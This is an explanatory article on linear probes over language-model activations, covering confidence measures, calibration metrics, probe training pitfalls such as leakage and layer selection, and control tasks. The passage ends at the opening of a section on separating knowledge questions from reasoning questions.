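# Linear probes on language model activations: question types and model confidence

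## What are activations, linear probes and model confidence?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to find out whether those numbers reveal some property of the input or output. For a language model, the property might be the topic of a question or the truth of a claim. Much recent work concerns two other properties, question type and confidence. Work on question type tests whether the internal numbers differ between questions that mainly require learned facts ("What is the capital of Peru?") and questions that require working out, as in arithmetic or logic. As for confidence, a language model often gives wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones. A user can ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, but the model generates that percentage as text, just as it generates the answer. A probe gives a separate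 estimate based on the model's internal numbers, which often disagrees with the stated percentage.

### One question on its way through a model

Suppose a user types "Who was the third president of the United States?" into a language model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. The program splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Each vector is a list of numbers, several thousand long in a mid-sized model. At this stage, the vector for "third" is the same in every sentence.

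The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer has an attention step, through which the vector at one token takes in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "president" can pick up "third". It also has a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), that works on each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, one layer computes

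x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

This running vector is the token's residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it mathematically in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, credits them with the idea of the residual stream. For probes, an activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Twelve tokens in a model with forty layers produce 480 activations, and a researcher has to choose which to read.

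The usual choice is the last token of the prompt. Attention in these models only looks backwards, so the vector at "third" holds nothing about the words that follow it, and the last token is the only one whose vector can draw on the whole question. It is also the vector from which the model produces its next word. After the final layer the model multiplies it by a large matrix and gets one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

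p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher T flattens the distribution. The model picks a token, such as "Thomas", adds it to the text and runs again to pick the next one.

"The last token" can refer to different positions, which matters for confidence. A probe at the end of the question can only forecast, because the model has not yet produced an answer. After the answer, the vector can also reflect the answer itself. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compares the two positions. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, separately examine the line break directly after the answer and the colon after which the model has to state its confidence.

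### Why the weights have to be open

All of this requires access to the model's internals while it runs. A customer who uses a model through a company's interface gets text back, and sometimes token probabilities, but no activations. Kale's study covers two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and five open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that are set in training). Stated confidence was the only measure available for the closed models, but the open-weight models could also be probed. A company can probe its own closed models, but outsiders cannot repeat the work. Kumaran and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind, ran their main experiments on the company's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, so others can check them.

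Researchers usually probe models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. These are about a hundredth the size, or less, of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and led the open-weight models on three coding and agent benchmarks that Amazon (2026) published in December.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's frozen activations to predict a label they choose. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a prediction.

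Kale's probe for correctness is a typical case. With h for the activation, w for the weights, b for the constant and z = 1 for a right answer, it is

p(z = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To see it at work, shrink the activation to two numbers, h = (2, −1), and let training have settled on w = (0.5, −1) and b = −0.5. The sum is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe puts the chance of a right answer at 82%. The weights w have as many entries as the activation and are therefore a direction in the same space. The probe measures how far each activation lies along that direction and ignores everything else about it. Researchers fit w and b on one set of questions and score the probe on another.

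Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers, before today's language models existed, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. At every layer, they trained a separate linear classifier, softmax(W·h + b), to predict the image's category from that layer's activations h. They blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network, so the probes measured the layers without changing them. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probe's error on ImageNet photographs was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The error fell at almost every step in between, although the network had not been explicitly trained to make the categories linearly separable in its middle layers.

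That result looks odd at first, because each layer computes only from the output of the layer below, so it can preserve or lose information about the image but can't add any. Alain and Bengio explained that a probe measures how easy the information is to use. They compared a photograph of a lion with a hex dump of the same file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person would need the photograph to recognize the lion in time to run away. So when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. In a language model, the rule that layers can't add information applies to the vectors of all tokens taken together, but attention moves information between tokens, so the vector at the last token can gain information about the question from one layer to the next.

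Alain and Bengio also ran their probes on an untrained network with random weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the random layers alone reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. So a high score does not by itself show that the network learned the property during training. The probes in these experiments also predicted the same categories that the image networks had to output, whereas probes on language models often target a label, such as "this is a reasoning question", that nobody trained the model to produce. The 2016 work is not evidence about language models, but the method has hardly changed since.

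A probe only reads activations, so researchers also change them to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the output changes. Ablation removes a component or direction, or replaces it with an average, to see whether the output depends on it. Patching copies an activation from one run into another to see what information it carries.

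### Three measures of confidence

Model confidence can mean at least three things, and these differ often enough that a result about one may not hold for the others.

Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of each token's probability given the ones before. It takes no extra computation, but it measures confidence in a wording as much as in a fact. A model that is sure who the first president was still splits its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and longer phrasings. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that the largest of the models tested gave well-calibrated probabilities in this format, so about 70% of the options given a probability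 of about 70% were right. Accuracy and calibration both got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above".

They also briefly tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. These models' probabilities looked badly calibrated, since such training tends to concentrate probability on a few favoured outputs. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three different evaluations. Most of the models in recent probing studies have had some training of this kind, so their raw token probabilities are a less reliable measure of confidence than the multiple-choice result suggests.

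Measuring agreement across repeated samples is another way to avoid the problem of wording. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers match. If seven runs in ten name Jefferson, the confidence is 0.7. This works on closed models too, but ten samples take ten times as much computing as one, and for longer answers a person or a program has to decide which ones mean the same thing. A model that has firmly learned something false will also give the same wrong answer in all ten runs, which gives that answer a confidence of 1.0.

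Stated confidence is what the model replies when asked how sure it is, either as a number or as a phrase such as "almost certain". Papers also call it verbal or verbalised confidence. Kumaran and colleagues have the model pick from a list of confidence classes, then convert each class to the midpoint of its numerical range. Kale asks for a probability twice, once before the model answers and once after. Stated confidence is popular because anyone can collect it from any model. It is also the least direct of the three measures, because the model generates it as new output, whereas a token probability is part of how the model produced its answer. Nothing in the architecture forces a stated 90% to match the token probability or any other quantity.

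### Scoring confidence: ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

Whichever measure a researcher uses, the result is a list of N answers, each with a confidence pᵢ between 0 and 1 and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers commonly compute three scores from this list.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with the share of right answers. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, and in each bin m, with nₘ answers, takes the gap between the average confidence and the accuracy:

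ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is perfect. ECE depends on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equally many predictions in each, while others use bins of equal width, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

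Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a model that says 50% every time scores 0.25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, meaning how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

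AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ · P(p_right = p_wrong)

Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Only the order counts, so halving every confidence would leave AUROC exactly where it was.

A model can have a fairly low ECE even when its AUROC is no better than chance. Suppose a model answers twenty questions, stating 90% confidence on ten and 60% on the other ten, and gets six right in each group. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.30 in the first group and matches it in the second, so ECE is ½ · 0.30 + ½ · 0 = 0.15, which is fairly small by the standards of this literature. For AUROC, the 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones make 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 24 pairs, the wrong one does in 24, and the other 48 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (24 + 24) / 96 = 0.5, which means the model's confidence is useless for telling its right answers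 from its wrong ones.

The table compares that model with two other imaginary models that have the same twelve right answers and eight wrong ones. Each stated value forms its own bin.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten answers, 60% on ten, six right in each group | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all twenty | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 45% on every right answer, 35% on every wrong one | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1 |

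The model that gives 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the last row is very badly calibrated, but a user who accepted only answers with confidence above 40% would never accept a wrong one. Its fault is also much easier to fix, because a simple rescaling can turn 45% into 95% and 35% into 5%, while no rescaling can make a constant 60% rank the answers. The Brier score combines calibration and ranking and is almost the same for the last two models here, so it is a poor guide to which fault a model has.

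Real models fall between these extremes. Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B. The ECE is close to that of the twenty-question example, but here confidence does help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

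ECE also depends on the mix of questions. A model that gets 90% of a test right will have a near-perfect ECE if it states 90% confidence on every question. Kale guards against this by selecting questions so that neither right nor wrong answers make up more than 65% of a dataset.

### Early evidence that models can predict their own correctness

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic started with calibrated multiple-choice answers and then went further, using the company's own models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Those models are long out of date, but the paper remains the standard early statement that a language model can predict whether it is right, and later studies still use its two main constructions.

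To measure P(True), the researchers had the model answer a question, then showed it the answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of the token for "true". This is the probability of a judgement about the answer, not of the answer's wording. P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably calibrated with twenty. On short answers, it also improved when the model was shown five of its own attempts before judging one of them. Answers with P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

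P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is estimated before the model gives any answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the target. They added an extra output to the model, read at the last token of the question, and trained it to predict that share. This is close to a linear probe in form, but they fine-tuned the entire model along with the new output, so the activations could change to suit the task. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not whether the information was linearly readable in the original activations.

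In one version the classifier trained on TriviaQA alone, a set of trivia questions. In another it also trained on arithmetic, on short Python programming tasks and on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Neither version trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. Kadavath and colleagues give these scores for the 52-billion-parameter model:

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on four tasks |
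|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The classifier trained on trivia generalized unevenly to other question types. On arithmetic, its ranking was excellent from the start, but its Brier score was poor until its training included arithmetic. The model in the last row of the earlier table was similarly well ordered but badly scaled. On the GSM8K word problems, the classifier's ranking was weak, at 0.624. The researchers warn that its Brier scores there make it look better than it is, because the language model failed most of the problems, so a low estimate was nearly always close to right.

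They also acknowledged that a classifier that predicts which questions a model will get right may have learned only which questions are hard for anyone, which requires no self-knowledge. They tested this with two models of roughly equal ability but different training data, and found that a classifier predicted its own model's successes somewhat better than the other's. When they swapped the training labels, so that a model was trained on what the other one knew, it generalised slightly worse. General difficulty may therefore explain much of the scores in the table, and the same objection applies to a probe on frozen activations.

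## How is a linear probe trained and tested?

Training a linear probe takes little computing power. Kale ran all his open-weight models and trained every probe on them with two consumer graphics cards. Interpreting a good score is harder, because a probe trained on a few hundred questions can succeed by memorising them or by using something that happens to correlate with the label.

### From questions to vectors

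The researcher first labels each item, usually with a 0 or a 1. For his correctness probes, Kale had the models answer each question, then used a program to compare factual answers with a list of accepted ones and mathematical answers with the correct result. This method marks a correct answer as wrong if its wording is unexpected, and the probe then trains on the wrong label. Question-type labels often come from the dataset a question belongs to, so the probe may learn only to tell the datasets apart.

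Labels can also come from altering text. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They labelled the originals "grammatical" and the copies "ungrammatical". When a language model checked 5,000 of the pairs, it classified about 94% of the damaged copies as ungrammatical, so roughly 6% of the "ungrammatical" labels were wrong.

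Next the researcher picks a token position. Kale reads the last token of the prompt that asks the model for its confidence, and Wang and colleagues read the last token of the sentence, which is generally a punctuation mark. If every prompt ends in the same phrase, the last token is identical for all questions, so any difference between the vectors must come from earlier tokens through attention. If some prompts end in a question mark and others in a full stop, the probe can rely on the punctuation alone. The researcher can also average the vectors over the whole answer. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* for diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly revising a partly masked text instead of adding one token at a time.

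Researchers don't know in advance which layer is best, so they usually train a separate probe at each of several layers. Kale uses every eighth layer. To collect data for the probes, researchers run the model once on each question, with its weights fixed, and save the chosen activation vector at each selected layer. This produces a table for each layer, with one row per question and one column per entry of the vector.

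Many researchers rescale this table before fitting the probe. Kale standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. He then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and keeps 128 of them. PCA does not use the labels, so it can discard a direction that matters for the label if the activations vary little along it. He computes the means, standard deviations and components on the training questions alone and applies them unchanged to the others, so no information about the test questions leaks into the fit.

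### Fitting the direction

Logistic regression is the most common way to fit a probe with two classes. With hᵢ for the activation of item i, yᵢ for its label (0 or 1) and pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b) for the probe's estimate, Wang and colleagues choose w and b to minimise

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

The sum is the cross-entropy, which grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term is an L2 penalty, a constant α times the sum of the squared weights. It is a form of regularisation that discourages the probe from using very large weights to fit chance patterns in the training set.

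Ridge regression replaces the cross-entropy with squared error, which makes it suitable for targets that are not simply yes or no. Wang and colleagues use it to predict the log-probability that a model assigns to a sentence. If H is the table of activations, t is the list of targets, and both have an average of zero, ridge regression minimises

Σᵢ (tᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

and the best weights follow directly:

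w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀt

where I is the identity matrix and λ does the job of α.

The difference in means needs no optimisation at all. The researcher averages the activations in each class and subtracts:

v = mean(h | y = 1) − mean(h | y = 0)

An item's score is the projection of its activation onto the direction v. Miglani and colleagues use this method for their correctness probe, where one class contains programs that pass their tests and the other contains programs that fail.

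These methods can give quite different directions on the same data. In a simple example, each activation has two entries. The second is noise, n, and the first is n plus a signal, which is +1 for reasoning items and −1 for knowledge items. With n equal to −2, 0 and 2, the reasoning items are at (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 2), and the knowledge items are at (−3, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 2).

The reasoning items average (1, 0) and the knowledge items (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0). It points along the first entry and ignores the second. But the first entry alone is a mediocre guide, because the knowledge item at (1, 2) has a higher value there than the reasoning item at (−1, −2). Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the noise and leaves exactly +1 or −1. Ridge regression with no penalty finds this solution: with targets of +1 and −1, HᵀH has 22 and 16 on its diagonal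 and 16 elsewhere, Hᵀt is (6, 0), and the formula gives w = (1, −1). That is 45 degrees away from the difference in means. Raising λ turns the ridge direction towards the difference in means:

| Method | Direction | AUROC on the six items |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, λ = 0 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 16 | (2, −1) | 0.94 |
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 0.78 |

In logistic regression, the penalty likewise affects the direction of the weights as well as their size. With a very weak penalty, the direction approaches (1, −1), and with a very strong one, it approaches the difference in means. The example also shows why a weight is hard to interpret. The second entry has the same average in both classes but still gets a weight of −1, because subtracting it removes some of the noise in the first.

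Using the correlation is clearly better on six points with a perfect pattern, but it is harder on real activations. With 5,120 entries, a common width for models of this size, the difference in means requires 5,120 averages per class, while a method that uses correlations depends on about 13 million variances and covariances. A few hundred questions are too few to estimate those reliably, which is why researchers use strong penalties and reduce the data with PCA first.

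Some researchers use an L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Wang and colleagues applied one to the joined activations of all layers, then refitted an L2 probe on the entries with nonzero weights. Probes on as few as 0.01% of the entries, about ten numbers, still worked well. However, probes on randomly chosen entries also did better than one might expect, so the information can also be found in other entries.

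### Why training accuracy means nothing

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 750 questions, with activations of 5,120 entries, and it classifies every training question correctly. This result was guaranteed. To fit the labels perfectly it is enough to find weights and a constant with

w·hᵢ + b = tᵢ for i = 1, …, 750

where tᵢ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. That is 750 linear equations in 5,121 unknowns. If the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie on a plane and so on up through the higher dimensions, the equations don't conflict and there are infinitely many solutions. The argument never uses what the labels mean. It works just as well if the researcher tosses a coin for each question, and it works for all 2⁷⁵⁰ possible ways of labelling the set.

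On new questions, the coin-toss probe would be right half the time. Only this held-out score is informative. Kale splits 1,800 questions into 1,080 for training and 720 for testing, then sets aside 108 of the training questions as a validation set for choosing the layer, which leaves 972 to fit the weights. After PCA the probe has only 129 free parameters, so it can no longer fit every labelling of 972 questions, but its training score will still overstate its accuracy on new ones.

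The training score is still unreliable when a probe is trained with a penalty. The penalty discourages perfect separation, but how much depends on its strength, which the researcher has to set using other data. Wang and colleagues hold back 20% of their damaged and undamaged sentences to choose the penalty strength, α, and the layer.

### Errors that survive a held-out split

A random split protects against memorisation only if the test items are new. Many question sets are built from templates, contain paraphrases, or include several answers to one question. If such near-duplicates fall on both sides of the split, the probe can match a test item to its near-duplicate in the training set and repeat that label. If a fifth of the test questions have a near-duplicate with the same label in the training set, a probe that can only match near-duplicates gets that fifth right and half of the rest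 by chance, so its accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. With 750 test questions, this result would be statistically significant.

Splitting the data by group keeps related examples from appearing in both the training and test sets. Miglani and colleagues have several attempts at each programming problem, some that pass and some that fail. They divide the data into five parts, or folds, and test on each fold in turn after training on the other four, keeping all attempts at a problem in the same fold. With a random split, the probe could have learned which problems are easy and used that to score other attempts at the same problems. The same precaution applies to questions that share a template or ask about the same person or place.

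Choosing the layer with the best test score can inflate results even with a perfect split. Suppose the activations of a 40-layer model contain no usable signal, and a researcher tests one probe per layer on 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Each AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the 40 scores were independent, the highest would average about 0.59, and a paper that included only the best layer would report a weak signal where none exists. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller. But researchers often choose the token position, the penalty and the prompt in the same way, and each choice adds to the inflation.

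Miglani and colleagues report the highest AUROC across layers and acknowledge that they chose the layer using those same scores. When they reconstructed the curves across layers from summaries of their results, five of their six models peaked at a different layer from the one originally selected. Layer selection alone is unlikely to explain AUROC values as high as theirs, roughly 0.7 to 0.8, but the results would only weakly support a claim that correctness is most readable at one particular layer. Kale avoids inflating the score in this way by picking the layer on the validation questions and scoring only that layer on the test set. His choice of layer is still noisy because he picks the one with the lowest ECE, and 108 questions spread over ten bins leave about eleven per bin.

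Testing a probe on data from another source is more demanding. Wang and colleagues fitted and tuned their probes only on the artificially damaged sentences, then tested them on three collections that linguists and other researchers had assembled to test grammaticality. A probe that had only learned to detect random deletion and shuffling would have failed on these collections. The probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's own sentence probabilities did. Probes trained on English also worked to some extent in other languages. On a Swedish set, the probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for sentence probability.

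### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that scores far above chance on held-out data may have learned part of the task itself, rather than just reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, which earlier probes had predicted very accurately from language model activations. They built a control task with the same words and the same 45 tags, but assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog", for example, might always be tagged as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to identify the word from its activation and memorize the arbitrary tag.

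Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The results below come from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that does not use the transformer architecture. An MLP here is a probe with one hidden layer between the activation and the output.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
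| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on held-out sentences, but the linear probe still got 71% of meaningless tags right, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. The problem of near-duplicates therefore affects linear probes too. Fewer hidden units, fewer training sentences or a well-chosen L2 penalty made the MLPs more selective, but dropout didn't do so reliably, although it was then the most popular form of regularisation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a probe during training.

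Selectivity also changed the comparison of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation is that the probe does slightly better on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, rather than because it represents grammar better.

Whole questions rarely repeat the way words do, so later work has had to assign the random labels to something else that repeats. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles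 the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A study of question types could assign random labels to topics or templates in the same way.

A looser version of the control is common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. If every item gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new items, however much it memorises, so selectivity is accuracy minus chance. This version is useful for detecting leaks and programming errors, but unlike the 2019 control, it doesn't measure a probe's ability to memorise. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels across whole sequences in tasks such as parity (whether a count is odd or even). Its control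 probes score between 49.8% and 50.2%, where chance is 50%, while the real probes score above 99.9%.

Others object to the original control as well. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the best possible probe for the control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that memorise badly. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves a lot of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random tags reflects only the probe. Its prompt-based method reached 74.48% on such a task, which would make it the least selective method compared, although the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way. Hewitt and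 Liang's own comparison of layers supports this objection, since the same linear probe scored six points higher on random tags with one layer than with the other. Selectivity is most useful for ruling out memorisation of each word's tag. It doesn't detect confounds, so a probe that separates two datasets by their formatting can still be highly selective.

### How much information is in an activation?

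Pimentel and colleagues went further and asked what probing is supposed to estimate. Their answer is the mutual information between the label T and the activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For two equally common question types, H(T) is 1 bit. A probe's average cross-entropy on new items can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error, so each probe gives a lower bound:

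I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

If a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits, the activation contains at least 0.7 bits about the type. A better probe raises this bound, whatever its architecture, so on this view researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They also wouldn't have to decide whether the activation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task, because both descriptions refer to the same quantity.

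The model computes the activation R from the text S alone, and its layers can't add information, so I(T; R), the information the activation contains about the label T, can't exceed I(T; S). Pimentel and colleagues also assume that two different sentences never produce exactly the same vector, which is very plausible for long vectors of real numbers. In that case one could in principle recover the sentence from the activation, so the activation contains exactly as much information about the label as the text does, and no experiment is needed to establish this.

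A person can usually identify a question's type from its text, for example by telling a mathematics problem from a trivia question. The text also determines whether the model answers correctly if the weights are fixed and the model always picks its most likely token, as in Kale's experiments. A sufficiently powerful predictor could therefore work out from the text whether the answer will be right, if only by running a copy of the model.

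A probe can still measure how easily a simple method extracts the information, which is also how Alain and Bengio interpreted their results on images. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation and urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly, but do not offer a definition. Their experiments show why comparisons matter more than raw scores. They tested how much BERT, an early transformer, reveals about parts of speech beyond what fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, reveals. BERT revealed more than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In English, BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, compared with 0.39 for fastText.

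In Turkish, the estimated gain from BERT over fastText was −0.13 bits. In theory the gain can't be negative, because one could derive a word's fastText vector from its BERT vector. The estimate was negative because the probes are imperfect. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) expresses the error as the difference between two distances, each between one probe's predictions and the true probabilities. The estimate is reliable when both probes fit about equally well, but researchers can't check that directly.

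Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of t₁ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all n labels. With K classes, block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n and p_j for the probe trained on the first t_j labels, the total is

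L = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ p_j(labels from t_j + 1 to t_{j+1})

with j running from 1 to S − 1. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.15 bits. Suppose there are 1,000 labels in two equal classes, and one probe predicts this well after 100 examples. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.15, or about 237 bits. If another needs 500 examples before it improves on guessing, the total is about 576 bits. The two probes may have the same accuracy at the end, but the first set of activations makes the labels much easier to learn.

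Voita and Titov applied this method to the earlier control task. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, an MLP probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the random tags was much longer (302 kilobits against 173). The accuracy ranking of the upper two layers also changed with the random seed, while their code lengths remained clearly different. The method is also practical for small studies because it uses ordinary probes trained on growing portions of the data. However, its result still depends on the type of probe, and a superficial difference between two datasets would produce a very short code.

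### Linear or non-linear probes?

A linear probe is a natural standard for measuring how easily a property can be extracted from activations. It is less able than a more complex probe to compute the property itself, and it produces a direction that researchers can use for steering or ablation. The model's own components also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, after some rescaling, so later layers can readily use information that a linear probe can find. Hewitt and Liang found that the most selective probes were linear, or bilinear when the task concerned pairs of words.

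Simple probes can miss information because models need not store everything linearly. When Hewitt and Liang predicted which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically, a bilinear probe reached 89.0% accuracy and a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. Using only the bilinear probe would have underestimated what the activations reveal. Pimentel and colleagues add that the number of layers in a probe is a crude measure of how hard information is to extract.

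Recent comparisons mostly favour linear probes for small datasets. Kale trained four kinds of correctness probe on 600 questions per domain. On factual questions, probes that read the activations before the model answered had an average ECE of 0.156 with logistic regression, 0.220 with ridge regression, 0.354 with one hidden layer and 0.401 with two. He takes this as a sign that the information is largely linearly separable. But the comparison covers only calibration, and an overfitted network tends to give extreme probabilities, which raise its ECE even if it ranks answers well. Without AUROC figures for the same probes, the result is weak evidence about how the model represents correctness, though it is a good reason to use logistic regression on 600 examples.

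*Refit the Probe* compares linear probes with probes that have one hidden layer, using models trained for artificial sequence tasks. In one transformer layer, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the larger probe 0.969. The gap was wider in a layer of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, where the linear probe scored 0.804 and the larger probe 0.852. On models trained with a different kind of supervision, the larger probe was generally worse, for example scoring 0.525 when the linear probe scored 0.560. Because the larger probe sometimes does better, it is worth trying a small non-linear probe when a linear one fails, before concluding that the information is missing.

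### What to check in a probing paper

- The score should come from held-out items, and the paper should give the number of training items, the number of dimensions and the share of the most common class.
- Paraphrases, questions from one template and repeated answers to one question should all be on the same side of the split.
- The authors should have chosen the layer, token position and penalty on data other than the test set. If they report the best of many layers, look for the scores of the others.
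- A probe trained on shuffled labels should fall to chance. Miglani and colleagues shuffled the labels but kept the probe's scores fixed, and they note that a proper test requires refitting the probe after each shuffle.
- Since the text contains as much information as the activation, look for a simple classifier that sees only the text, or only the length and topic of the question. The probe's margin over it matters more than its distance from chance.
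- A test set from another source is stronger evidence than a random split of the same one.
- If the paper interprets the direction itself, check whether it comes from logistic regression or from a difference in means, and whether the conclusion holds for both.

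## Do activations separate knowledge questions from reasoning questions?

In the open-weight models researchers have tested, a single direction in the activations largely separates questions that require recalling facts from questions that require reasoning. It is less clear what this direction represents, or whether models use different components for the two kinds of question.

### Knowledge items and reasoning items

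A knowledge item is a question that a model answers mainly by recalling or applying learned facts. A reasoning item is one that it answers mainly by working from the information in the question, as in mathematics or logic. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives "What is the capital city of the USA?" as a typical memory question and "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?" as a typical reasoning question.

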